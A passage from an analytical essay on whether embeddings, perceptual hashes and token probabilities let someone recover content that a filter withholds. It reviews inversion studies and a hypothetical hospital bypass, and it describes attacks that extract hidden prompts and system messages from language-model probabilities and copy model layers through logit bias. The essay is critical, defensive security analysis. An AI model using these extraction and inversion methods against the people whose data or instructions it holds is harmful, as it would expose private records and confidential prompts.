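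For the simpler safe-or-unsafe decision, the probe was right 96% of the time. Always answering "unsafe" would have been right 80% of the time, because 80% of the prompts were unsafe, but the probe recognised 88% of the safe prompts as well as 97% of the unsafe ones. It did much worse on the blind test, which had equal numbers of each. AlDahoul and Zaki replaced the probe with a method that measured how close each vector was to known unsafe prompts. This method was right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

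Cloudflare's statement that vectors are "not meaningful for moderation" is therefore too broad. A text checker such as Llama Guard can't process them, but a classifier built for the right encoder can detect harmful meaning in them. Accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. When Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on vectors from five other encoders, F1 on Singlish was only 45 to 64. A gateway that handles many encoders would need a separate classifier for each, and might have to retrain a classifier whenever a provider updated its encoder.

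### Describing a vector in words

A probe can predict only the kind of label it was trained on. *ctELM* describes a more flexible method that trains a language model to write about whatever a vector represents. The researchers wanted to make embeddings of clinical trials easier to interpret and to generate descriptions of plausible new trials, not to expose private text.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B a small network that converts an embedding into a form the model can process alongside ordinary words. They trained the combined model on about 190,000 published trial summaries and their embeddings. It learned five tasks: reproducing a summary, writing one of its sections, explaining the trial in plain language, listing what two trials had in common, and listing how they differed.

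The summaries averaged 304 tokens, far longer than the texts that Vec2Text usually recovers exactly. When the model tried to reproduce them, its versions' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the originals. But an automated judge gave these versions only 0.34 out of 1 for describing the same trial, based on the condition, study design, treatment and participants. The best Vec2Text variant scored 0.26, even though it had a separate vector for each section.

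A manual review of 25 outputs found errors such as these:

| Original | Model's version |
|---|---|
| Tropisetron | Granisetron, a related anti-nausea drug |
| 463 patients | 1,000 patients |
| 176 eyes of 152 patients | 100 eyes from 50 patients |
| Daily interruption of sedation | Daily sedation |

The model often got the subject right but a crucial detail wrong. In the last example, losing one word reversed the treatment. Such errors are hard to spot because the writing is fluent. In another test, two medically trained researchers compared real summaries with ones the model had generated from the average of two trials' vectors. They mistook the generated summary for the real one 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

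Embeddings may lose numbers particularly easily. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as who owned over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to numbers, but the vectors may still contain them. Vec2Text has recovered exact dates from short texts, and a probe trained on numbers might also do better than cosine similarity.

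### Harmful topics and harmful details

Knowing that a text concerns a dangerous subject is not the same as having information that someone could use to cause harm. If a probe shows that a stored document is about making a weapon, the person running it learns which document to look for, but not how to make the weapon. Usable instructions depend on exact materials, quantities and steps, and a plausible but wrong version may be useless. The clinical-trial model often changed details of this kind.

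The distinction matters less for some other kinds of content. A probe that correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis has already revealed the private information. A threat or an insult can be harmful even in a rough paraphrase, because its force doesn't depend on precise quantities.

The experiments strongly support the claim that vectors can reveal a harmful topic, at least when the classifier was trained on vectors of similar texts from the same encoder. They don't establish that anyone can recover usable harmful detail. Such recovery is plausible for a short harmful passage, because ordinary 32-token passages have been recovered exactly and nothing suggests that encoders treat harmful text differently. It is much less plausible for several pages of instructions encoded in one vector.

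None of the inversion experiments described so far specifically measured the recovery of harmful text. Elaasar and Lopes come closest to a test across subjects, but none of their five categories was harmful text. A convincing test would also need the baseline missing from their study, which here would be the same model's output when given the topic but not the vector.

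## What can be recovered from image embeddings

One wrong word in text recovered from an embedding can point to the wrong patient, as when "Anna has diabetes" comes back as "Emma has diabetes". A rebuilt photograph, however, can differ from the original in every pixel and still show a woman in a hospital bed. Exact match, the strictest score for text, is therefore of little use for images. Researchers instead check which objects the rebuilt picture contains, whose face it shows, or which words are legible.

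### Recovered and invented detail

Image generators produce sharp pictures even when they lack the information to get the details right. Suppose the embedding of a scanned bill is consistent with either a 3 or an 8 in one position. A model trained to minimize average error would draw a grey blur between the two, and the reader could see that the digit was uncertain. An image generator draws one of the digits clearly, and it may be the wrong one.

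Much of a picture rebuilt from an embedding has to come from what the generator learned about other photographs. A small colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, or about 393,000 bits at 8 bits each, while a face-recognition vector of 512 numbers can hold only 8,192 bits at 16 bits each. Photographs are predictable, so they need far fewer bits than the raw count suggests, but the generator still has to guess many details, and some of its guesses will be correct.

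Researchers have several ways to separate recovered detail from invented detail:

- They run the same generator without the vector. Anything it gets right is guesswork.
- They skip the rebuilding and return the most similar image from a public collection. This measures how much images of the same kind have in common.
- They rebuild an image twice from different random starting points. Details that change between the two versions are probably invented, though a detail that stays the same could be the same wrong guess made twice.
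- They judge the result with a recognition model that played no part in the rebuilding. Otherwise, a method might score well by producing features that only one encoder responds to.

### Early experiments

Image inversion began as a way to study neural networks. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) found that several layers of an image-recognition network kept photographically accurate information about the input. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from a recognition network's internal values. They recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the recognition network's final output, a list of probabilities for each image category.

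Most of this work used hidden states, which hold more information than a single embedding. The result for category probabilities is more surprising, because the probabilities are only meant to indicate what kind of thing the image shows.

### Objects and scenes in general image embeddings

Many image-search systems use encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP, which gives a picture of a dog a vector close to the one for the words "a dog". In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single vector reveals about a photograph, using CLIP and encoders made by Google, Cohere and Nomic. They converted each vector into the form used by a known encoder, much as *ALGEN* does for text. They then looked up the closest descriptive tags and had language models turn them into captions.

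The method seldom found the exact tags, scoring below 0.25 out of 1. When the researchers also accepted tags with similar meanings, the score reached about 0.8. But that score came from comparing the tags with those the method found using the known encoder's own vector of the same photograph, so it shows that conversion preserved meaning, but not that the tags were correct. Scores against the true tags were substantially lower.

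Chen and colleagues also generated rough pictures from the vectors and asked other AI models to describe them. The pictures alone were enough to recover nearly half of the objects. Descriptions of the overall scene scored between about 0.75 and 0.88, but relations between objects, such as who is holding what, scored as low as 0 to 0.10 with two of the three models. An embedding may therefore reveal that a photograph shows a kitchen but not what anyone in it is doing.

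The researchers scored captions with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. Using 10,000 matched pairs of vectors to learn the conversion produced captions that scored nearly 50 against captions written from the true tags. Using a single pair still produced scores above 20, and the paper concludes that leaking even one data point leaves embeddings vulnerable.

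The method's own formula contradicts that conclusion. Let v be the one leaked vector and a its counterpart from the known encoder. The method then converts any new vector x into

(x · v / v · v) × a

The part in brackets is a single number, so every photograph converts to a multiple of the same vector a. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so all photographs for which that number is positive get the same tags, regardless of content. A score of about 20 is therefore roughly the score of one fixed caption, and the method's improvement is the rise from there to nearly 50.

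Representations with one vector for each small area of the image reveal more. In *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), pictures rebuilt from CLIP features of this kind keep the layout, people's poses and facial expressions, and their apparent age and skin tone. The researchers then trained a small network to alter the features so that an image generator would rebuild the pictures less accurately, even after being retrained on the altered features. The rebuilt pictures looked much less like the originals, while image classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level. Altered features can therefore hide what a particular room or person looks like and still reveal what kind of scene it is.

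### Face-recognition templates

A face-recognition system usually stores a vector of each person's face, called a template, instead of the photograph. To check someone's identity, it computes a template from a new photograph and accepts the person if the two templates are similar enough. Storing templates is partly a privacy measure. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese rules, in force since June 2025, under which organisations generally may not keep raw face images without consent and are to use extracted features instead.

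Researchers usually report the percentage of rebuilt faces that a recognition system accepts as the right person. This percentage depends on how strict the system is, so they first set it to wrongly accept a fixed share of pairs of different people, usually 1% or 0.1%. A method that recovered nothing would also score about that share.

Shen and colleagues rebuilt faces from the templates of ArcFace, a widely used recognition model. The table shows how often ArcFace and ElasticFace accepted the rebuilt faces at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. ElasticFace was not used to train the method.

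| Rebuilt face compared with | Judged by ArcFace | Judged by ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|
| The original photograph | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Other photographs of the same person | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Other photographs, in a collection with large age differences | 33.0% | 24.9% |

The 99.9% is the least informative of these figures, because the method was trained to produce faces that ArcFace would match to the original. The 94.1% is much stronger evidence. A different model recognised the person in other photographs, so the method must have recovered features of the face and not just of one picture. The rates in the last row are lower, but real photographs of a person taken decades apart can also fail to match.

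Shen and colleagues show examples of faces rebuilt by earlier methods that recognition systems accepted even though the eyes or mouth were visibly different from the original. In a survey, 85% of participants judged the faces from their new method closer to the originals than those from competing methods. The survey only compared methods, so it doesn't establish that a stranger could recognise someone from a rebuilt face.

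*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) includes tests on embeddings from four face recognition systems designed to protect privacy. Four other recognition models, set to a 1% false acceptance rate, accepted on average 68% to 84% of the faces rebuilt from these systems, compared with 77% and 84% for two ordinary systems. Most such privacy designs disguise the input photograph but do not directly protect the output embedding.

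In a control test, the researchers gave the templates to the same image generator without first converting them to a form it could use. Acceptance fell to between 5% and 8%, which supports the result. They also instructed the generator to draw every face as a front portrait, so the angle of the head in a rebuilt picture gives no information about the original photograph.

All these methods learned from templates that the researchers had obtained by querying the target encoder. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid needing that encoder by training on five others, chosen to represent the main ways recognition models arrange their templates. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people, 88% to 99% of the faces rebuilt from those five encoders' templates matched the original photograph. For six encoders not used in training, 25% to 37% matched, compared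 with about 0.1% for four earlier methods, which is no better than chance.

That result needs independent replication. Different encoders generally give the same face unrelated numbers, and each of the method's five main components scored close to chance on unfamiliar encoders when used on its own. The broader method was also less accurate on templates from familiar encoders. For ArcFace, 57% of its reconstructed faces matched other photographs of the same person, compared with 95% for the method trained on ArcFace alone.

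### Document pages stored as a thousand vectors

Some search systems treat document pages as pictures so that they can find tables and diagrams as well as text. The encoder divides each page into small square patches and produces one vector per patch, in order from left to right and top to bottom. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, tested whether someone with only these vectors could reproduce the page. This matters when a company keeps the pages in restricted storage but has another firm host the vectors.

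In the main experiment, a page had 1,241 vectors on average, each with 320 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages paired with their vectors, which took roughly a day on one data-centre chip. They then used it to rebuild 2,000 other pages from eight collections, including company finances, pharmaceuticals and physics slides. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which encoder had produced the vectors, because comparing them with the output of 13 public encoders identified the right one in all 26,000 trials.

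The study used three main scores. The first is the percentage of the original page's words that text-recognition software found in the rebuilt page. The second counts only "sensitive tokens", meaning numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. This definition is broad, since it includes ordinary words that begin sentences. The third records whether a search using the rebuilt page ranked the original first among 19,252 pages.

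| Method and stored vectors | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding, unaltered vectors | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Rebuilding, vectors pooled 3 to 1 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Rebuilding, vectors pooled 9 to 1 | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Rebuilding, shuffled vectors | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Rebuilding, shuffled vectors with order restored | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
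| Most similar public page, no rebuilding | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Generator without any vectors | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last two rows are the controls. Without the vectors, the generator got almost no words right, so its training can't explain the 47.4%. Returning the most similar public page is a stronger control because pages of the same kind share a lot of vocabulary. Reconstruction from unaltered vectors still recovered twice as many words and three times as many sensitive tokens. Two reconstructions from the same vectors agreed with each other no more than each agreed with the original, which suggests that the text they shared came from the page.

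The 98.4% measures how often a rebuilt page ranked its source first, not how complete the page was. Of the 44 pages on which the software could find fewer than 10% of the words, 75% still ranked their source first, because layout and half-formed letters were enough. Using the same encoder to make the vectors and rank the pages could have made the test circular, but the rate was still 97.7% when a different encoder was used for the ranking. Matching a page to its source tests resemblance and isn't a useful attack in itself, because someone who already has a document can encode it and compare the vectors directly.

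In one hand-picked part of a statistical table, 59 of the 60 recovered numbers were right, and the other had changed from 58 to 53. Elsewhere on the page, the generator sometimes repeated a digit, turning −25 into −255. Across all pages, only 47.5% of the words in the rebuilt versions appeared in the originals, though many of the errors in the paper's close-up examples involved only a letter or two. Someone without the original would have no direct way to tell that 53 was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing several versions of a page might help separate real text from invented text, but they didn't test this.

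### Why many vectors reveal more than one

The simplest reason is that the page's embedding has more capacity to hold information. A page with 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers each has about 397,000 numbers, roughly 130 times as many as the 3,072 in an embedding from OpenAI's larger text encoder.

Each vector also encodes less content. A 400-word page has about three vectors per word, so each one needs to encode only a few letters or a piece of a picture. Similarly, researchers have recovered short passages from text embeddings far more accurately than long ones.

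Finally, the order of the vectors shows where each patch belongs on the page. A single embedding has no such order, and its encoder summarises the whole page in one vector. A per-patch index is therefore closer to a set of hidden states than to a single embedding, and the 47% is not an estimate of how much text someone could recover from one embedding of a page.

### Pooling and shuffling the vectors

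Pooling merges similar vectors into averages, and companies already use it to save storage. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the index kept 99.2% of its search quality. At 9 to 1 it kept 97.8%, although the loss on French financial filings was 5.2%. Both ratios cut word recovery to about 8%, which is less than the attacker would get by returning the most similar public page.

Pooled vectors still leaked some information about their source page. With 3-to-1 pooling, that page typically ranked about 500th of the 19,252 pages, compared with near 9,600th by chance. Liu and colleagues say their failure to invert pooled vectors isn't evidence that pooling is safe, because they did not try to work out where on the page the merged vectors came from.

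Shuffling stores the same vectors in random order, which doesn't affect search results because the search system ignores the order. It seemed to protect pages about as well as pooling until the researchers roughly restored the order. They could do this because the encoder uses the whole page to compute each vector, so the vector carries traces of its patch's position. They trained a model on public pages to predict those positions. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, but using them to reorder the vectors raised the share of source pages ranked first from 3.8% to 93.5%.

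The wording was harder to restore. Word recovery rose only to 23.1%, about the same as for the most similar public page. For sensitive tokens, recovery was 21.2%, clearly higher than that page's 14.6%. Some rebuilt pages had the right words but whole lines at the wrong height. This would be expected if each vector holds the content of its own patch and the generator draws that content wherever the vector is placed.

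The results varied greatly between encoders. With a second encoder, which used fewer vectors and a lower image resolution, the source ranked first for 70.2% of rebuilt pages, but those pages contained only 7.9% of the words, compared with 22.3% for the most similar public page. Restoring a shuffled order raised the share ranked first only from 0.6% to 11.2%.

When the researchers trained a generator for the first encoder on the same collections as the second generator, it recovered 55.5% of the words, so the second generator's lower rate wasn't caused by its having fewer training pages. They couldn't determine which feature of the second encoder made it leak less. Both encoders belong to the same broad family, so the study doesn't show how common the higher rate is.

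### Vectors and hashes published in place of prohibited material

An organisation can also share vectors or similar codes in place of material it doesn't want to distribute. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reports that the filter of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, listed 17 blocked concepts only as CLIP vectors, and that researchers recovered the concepts.

Perceptual hashes raise a more serious concern, because each one comes from a particular picture. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone crops or resizes an image. Child-protection organisations share hashes of known abusive images with online platforms, which can then recognise copies without receiving the images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States also runs Take It Down, a service for people who want to stop the spread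 of sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. The person's own device computes the hash, and the image never leaves the device. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023.

The organizations that run these systems have said that nobody can turn the hashes back into pictures. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that Microsoft initially said this about PhotoDNA, its widely used hash. Take It Down told users that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values shared".

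Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, reported reconstructing rough likenesses of faces from four kinds of hash, including PhotoDNA and PDQ (which Take It Down uses). They used only public portraits of celebrities. In their published examples, the rebuilt faces often shared the original's hair colour, hair length and face shape.

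Much of each picture must have come from the image generator, because the hashes are so short. A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, a PDQ hash has 256, and an Apple NeuralHash has 96. The face templates described earlier can hold 8,192 bits. Of the four kinds of hash, PhotoDNA's were the longest and, in the researchers' judgement, gave the best likenesses.

The study's numerical scores are weaker evidence than its pictures. Hawkes and colleagues computed new hashes of the original and rebuilt faces and counted the bits that agreed. For faces rebuilt from PDQ hashes, the average was 55% to 66%, depending on the type of hash used for the comparison. Two unrelated hashes would agree on about half their bits by chance, so a score near 50% is almost no evidence that the rebuilt face resembles the original. Hawkes and colleagues instead interpret 50% agreement as half of the image's features being correct.

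The experiment also didn't test whether a person or a face-recognition system could identify anyone from the results. It contradicts the assurance that nobody can create an image from a hash, but it doesn't show that a hash could be used to identify who is in a picture or to reproduce the picture's particular content.

Hawkes and colleagues withheld their code and trained models and urged custodians to treat the hashes almost as carefully as the images. They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023. They had received no reply when they published, and the statement on the Take It Down website had not changed.

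## When a leak is also a way around the filter

Child-protection organisations share hashes so that platforms never have to receive the images. With most embeddings, it is less clear whether the person holding the vector gains anything from it. Premise 4 requires that they gain content they did not already have and that the system's own filter would have withheld from them. Whether they do depends mainly on who supplied the content and who receives the vector.

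| What the vector represents | Who receives it | Does the recipient gain withheld content? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own text | The caller | No |
| Someone else's text, which the filter would have masked | A contractor, a hosting company or a thief | Yes, if they can invert or probe the vector |
| A model's withheld answer or hidden states | The model's user | Yes in principle, but services seldom return such vectors |
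| Banned material, which the vector replaces | Anyone given the list of vectors | In part: so far, blocked topics and rough likenesses |

### Callers who embed their own text

People who embed their own text already have any information they could recover from the vector, so there is no bypass even if no guardrail checks the text or the vector.

The caller isn't always the end user, though. Suppose a recruitment website has a "find similar applicants" button. When a visitor clicks it, the site's program, which is the caller, embeds an application that the visitor can't open and sends the vector to the visitor's browser. The visitor could then learn something new by inverting the vector, because only the program had access to the text.

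### Records that the filter would have masked

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant. The hospital splits patient records into passages of a sentence or two and embeds them unmasked, so that a search for a name or condition finds the right record. A filter then masks names and diagnoses in the assistant's answers. If one passage is "Anna was told on Monday that she has diabetes", a clerk who asks about Monday's appointments sees "{NAME} was told on Monday that she has {DIAGNOSIS}".

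The hospital hires a contractor to speed up the search. The contractor can read the vectors and the record numbers but not the text. If they asked the assistant the clerk's question, they would get the same masked sentence, but if they invert the vector, they may get Anna's name and diagnosis. Somebody else supplied that content, the contractor didn't have it, and the filter would have removed it, so premise 4 is true.

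Premise 3 is plausible here too. Like the attacker Elaasar and Lopes assume, the contractor holds vectors from a known encoder and can query that encoder, but has no access to the source text. The passages are also short, and Vec2Text recovered most full names from clinical notes of similar length.

If the hospital had instead made one vector for each record of several pages, the name would probably be lost. The diagnosis might survive, because it takes so few bits to encode and the whole record is about it. The contractor could then link a diagnosis to a record number without knowing whose record it was, which would get around the mask on diagnoses but not the mask on names. If the database also stores the readable text beside each vector, as many do, the contractor can get around the filter by reading that text, without using the vectors at all.

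An input check might have intervened earlier, when the hospital embedded the record. What it would have done depends on its settings:

| Check on the text before embedding | What happens to Anna's passage | What the vector can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | It passes | Name and diagnosis |
| Harmful content only | It passes | Name and diagnosis |
| Personal information, set to block | The check rejects it if it spots the name | Nothing, but staff can't find the record |
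| Personal information, set to mask | "{NAME} was told on Monday that she has diabetes" | The diagnosis |

Most guardrail categories concern harmful content, which Anna's record doesn't contain. Guardrails cover private facts less consistently. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for them, and the hospital would have to write its own rule for diagnoses in AWS's filter.

The options in the last two rows of the table are stricter, but they make the search worse. A doctor can't find Anna by name unless her name was encoded in the vector. The hospital wants everyone to be able to search the text but almost nobody to be able to read it in full, and a single check during embedding can't achieve both.

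Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organisation that deletes its text and keeps only the vectors may still be keeping recoverable text. Without the text there would be no assistant and no output filter to bypass, so inverting the vectors would only be a leak, but Anna would be no better off.

### Withheld answers and hidden states

Suppose the assistant drafts an answer, and the program embeds the draft so that it can reuse answers to similar questions. The output check then blocks the draft. If the program also returns the vector, the user receives an embedding of the blocked text. This example fits premise 4 more exactly than any other, but it would be an odd design. The commercial embedding services described earlier return vectors of whatever the caller submits, not of another model's drafts.

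Hidden states could leak more than a single embedding, since they hold more information. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found facts in models' internal states that the models had instructions not to reveal. Customers of commercial services rarely receive hidden states. People who run an open model on their own computers can read them, but they also decide whether to use a filter.

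Many services do return a different numerical output, the probabilities of possible next tokens, and these turn out to be closely related to a hidden state. At each step the model computes a hidden state h and gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a fixed list of weights for that token. The scores are called logits. The model then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ · h)

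The bottom of the fraction is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare token i with some reference token r:

log(pᵢ / pᵣ) = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each comparison is therefore one linear equation about h. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this to show that if h has D numbers, D comparisons are normally enough to recover it, up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, they estimate that this takes the probabilities for roughly 4,600 of the 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary. Someone who has all the probabilities therefore has the model's last hidden state in another form.

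### Recovering prompts from probabilities

Companies often place a hidden prompt before the user's text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's next-token probabilities reveal that prompt. In a preliminary test, they replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Even when the changed word was far back in the text, the probabilities still differed, mostly for very unlikely tokens.

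They then trained a model on about 2.3 million prompts, paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 produced after each one. It recovered 27% of new prompts exactly from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version. Nazir's team improved on this by using the probabilities from many steps of the reply instead of one, since a model may not touch on some part of the prompt until later in its answer. These are the results for the chat version:

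| What the attacker sees | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply, as tested by Morris and colleagues | 0% | 26 |
| Text of the reply, with a later method | 21% | 57 |
| Probabilities at one step (Morris and colleagues) | 23% | 58 |
| Probabilities at 64 steps (Nazir and colleagues) | 51% | 79 |

The second row shows that by 2024 researchers could recover prompts from ordinary text nearly as well as the first method had from probabilities, so text output can also reveal a prompt. A text filter might not catch this, because the reply itself can be harmless. In an example from Morris's team, the answer "Bogota" suggests a question about Colombia's capital.

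Two other papers work from text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for services built on open models. *PTP* (2026) needs only the replies, but its formal definition of success includes any prompt that would lead the model to respond in much the same way. Such a prompt would be useful to somebody copying a chatbot's instructions, but less useful to somebody looking for a patient's name.

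A clerk at the hospital could try to use this method to unmask Anna, because the search puts the unmasked passage in the assistant's prompt. If the application passed token probabilities on to the clerk, they would carry some trace of that passage. But the method is weak at recovering names. In one reconstruction, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became a question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, with the sentence structure intact. The prompts in that study were also at most 64 tokens long, much shorter than a prompt filled with retrieved records.

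Hidden system messages, which most people would want to recover, were even harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues got BLEU scores of only 8 and 11 on two collections of them before giving their model any examples of system messages. They suspect that training discourages chat models from repeating such messages. Ordinary prompts were also harder to recover from Llama 3 Instruct than from the older Llama 2 Chat, and at most 33% of those from Llama 3 Instruct were recovered exactly.

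### Why providers restricted probabilities in 2024

Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was poor until their model had nearly the whole list of 32,000 probabilities. Commercial services show only the top few. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta suggest in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that this is because full lists are too large and expensive to send, and that providers may also want to prevent misuse. Until early 2024, customers of some services could work out the missing values because the services let them raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias, and reported the resulting probabilities.

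Google and OpenAI then restricted this because the two features together could be used to copy part of a model, a problem that had little to do with prompts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had used them to copy the final layer (the weights wᵢ in the equations above) of two older OpenAI models for under $20. The copy was exact up to a linear transformation. The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and they warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their 2024 blog post of the same name, Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

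Both companies limited requests that combine logit bias with reported probabilities, which left the attack possible but made it considerably more expensive. A customer noticed the change at once and reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the probabilities it reported. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

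The change also made prompt recovery harder, since that depends on the missing probabilities too, but the companies acted to protect their own models. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and argued that providers might do better to leave it open, because customers can use it to check whether a company has quietly changed the model it is serving.

Access to output probabilities has since become uneven. According to an OpenAI error message quoted by a forum user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support returning them. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models return them when reasoning is off. Fedzechkina and colleagues say in the October 2026 version of their paper that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 probabilities.

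Their own experiments at Apple suggest that 20 is enough for a small leak. They showed three open models an image and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained a particular object. They then trained probes to predict other things about the image from each model's numbers. The results for one model, Qwen3-VL, are typical. The first three rows come from computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes and the last from ordinary photographs.

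| Property of the image | Guessing | From the best hidden state | From the top 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 48% |
| Its material | 50% | 84% | 61% |
| Its size | 50% | 89% | 67% |
| Whether a person is present, when the question was about something else | 50% | 94% | 58% |

The colour result overstates how well the method works, because many of the questions named the colour ("Is there a blue sphere?"). Accuracy was lower for details that the question left out, though still above chance. An output filter that checks the word "yes" can't catch any of this. For most users the leak doesn't matter, since they supplied the image and can look at it. It would matter if the hospital's assistant answered questions about a scan that it didn't let the clerk see, but even then the clerk would learn very little about one picture from 58% accuracy,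 when chance is 50%.

My verdict on withheld answers and hidden states would therefore rest on access more than on technique.

### Vectors published in place of banned material

People who receive Stable Diffusion's list of blocked concepts, or a list of hashes of abusive images, don't have the originals. The concepts that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion's list leak what the filter checks for, but they include none of the pictures it blocks.

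The hashes are closer to a way around the filter, because each one comes from a particular picture. Researchers have rebuilt only rough likenesses from hashes, but even a rough likeness of a sexual image of a child may do harm. Sharing longer codes, such as face templates or per-patch vectors, would be much riskier than sharing hashes of a few hundred bits.

No input check can help here, because the organisation has to process the banned picture to compute its hash.

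### The objection that an embedding service writes nothing new

An ordinary embedding service only converts what somebody gives it, so it seems to have no forbidden content to get past a filter. It doesn't follow requests, so nobody can ask it for forbidden instructions and get them back as numbers. With chatbots, however, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2025), a guide from Germany's information security agency (BSI), notes that an encoded output can escape a text filter.

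This is a good objection to the idea that embedding services give people a new source of dangerous knowledge. It holds for callers who embed their own text, who probably account for most requests. It fails when the vector goes to someone who never had the text. The hospital already knew Anna's diagnosis when it embedded it, but the diagnosis would be new to the contractor. The objection also fails for a vector of a blocked draft, because another model wrote the draft.

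The hospital gave the contractor access to the vectors because it thought they were unreadable. Had it thought of them as a slightly damaged copy of the records, it would presumably have applied the same restrictions to both. A defender of the services could answer that the filter did its job and that the hospital's mistake was to give the contractor access. This is partly right, particularly in the case of a thief, whom no output filter could have stopped. The BSI guide tells operators of document-search systems to assess carefully who should have access to which information, and a hospital that applied this rule to its vectors as well as its documents would have avoided the problem. A better output filter wouldn't have helped, whether we call this a failure of access control or of filtering.

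### No end-to-end demonstration

None of the experiments described so far demonstrates a full bypass through an embedding endpoint. To demonstrate one, an experimenter would have to start with a working application with its filter on, obtain a vector through access that a real user has, and recover content that the filter withholds from that user. The inversion studies started with the vectors already available and involved no filter. The Stable Diffusion study involved a real product's filter, but recovered only the filter's list of topics.

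The hospital example therefore combines separate findings. Researchers have recovered names from the vectors of short clinical notes, and contractors and hosting companies do hold vectors without the text. Nobody in these studies measured how many masked names a contractor could recover from a store like the hospital's, with its own mix of passage lengths, abbreviations and unusual surnames.

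## Protections and how well they have held

The hospital could have protected Anna by altering the vectors before the contractor received them, or by restricting who received them. Researchers have mostly studied altering the vectors. Search needs only a vector's approximate position, but reconstructing the exact text depends on fine detail, so altering only that detail might prevent someone from reconstructing the notes while keeping the search working.

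### Adding random noise

The simplest alteration adds a small random amount to every number in the vector:

noisy vector = φ(x) + λε

Here φ(x) is the encoder's vector for the text x, ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise.

Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR vectors of 32-token texts. They measured search quality with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

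| Noise (λ) | Search quality (NDCG) | BLEU of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 looks like a bargain. It cost 2% of search quality and cut BLEU to 13% of its original value. Noise of 0.1 also stopped reconstruction, but it destroyed the search. (The paper's prose says that search survives noise of 0.1 while BLEU drops by 10%, but in its table that result belongs to 0.001.)

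For a vector of d numbers, the noise has a typical length of λ√d. GTR's vectors have 768 numbers, so the noise length is about 0.28 when λ is 0.01 and 2.8 when λ is 0.1. The vectors themselves have a length of about 1 at most, so the stronger noise overwhelms them. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections and warn that the noise level needs precise tuning.

Noise also protects wording better than meaning. *ALGEN* added noise of 0.05 to GTR vectors of film reviews, and the reconstructions scored a ROUGE-L of about 10, close to the 7 for random vectors. A classifier could still tell positive reviews from negative ones 83.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% without noise. Morris and colleagues likewise caution that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out inferences about a patient's treatment.

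### Recovering text through the noise

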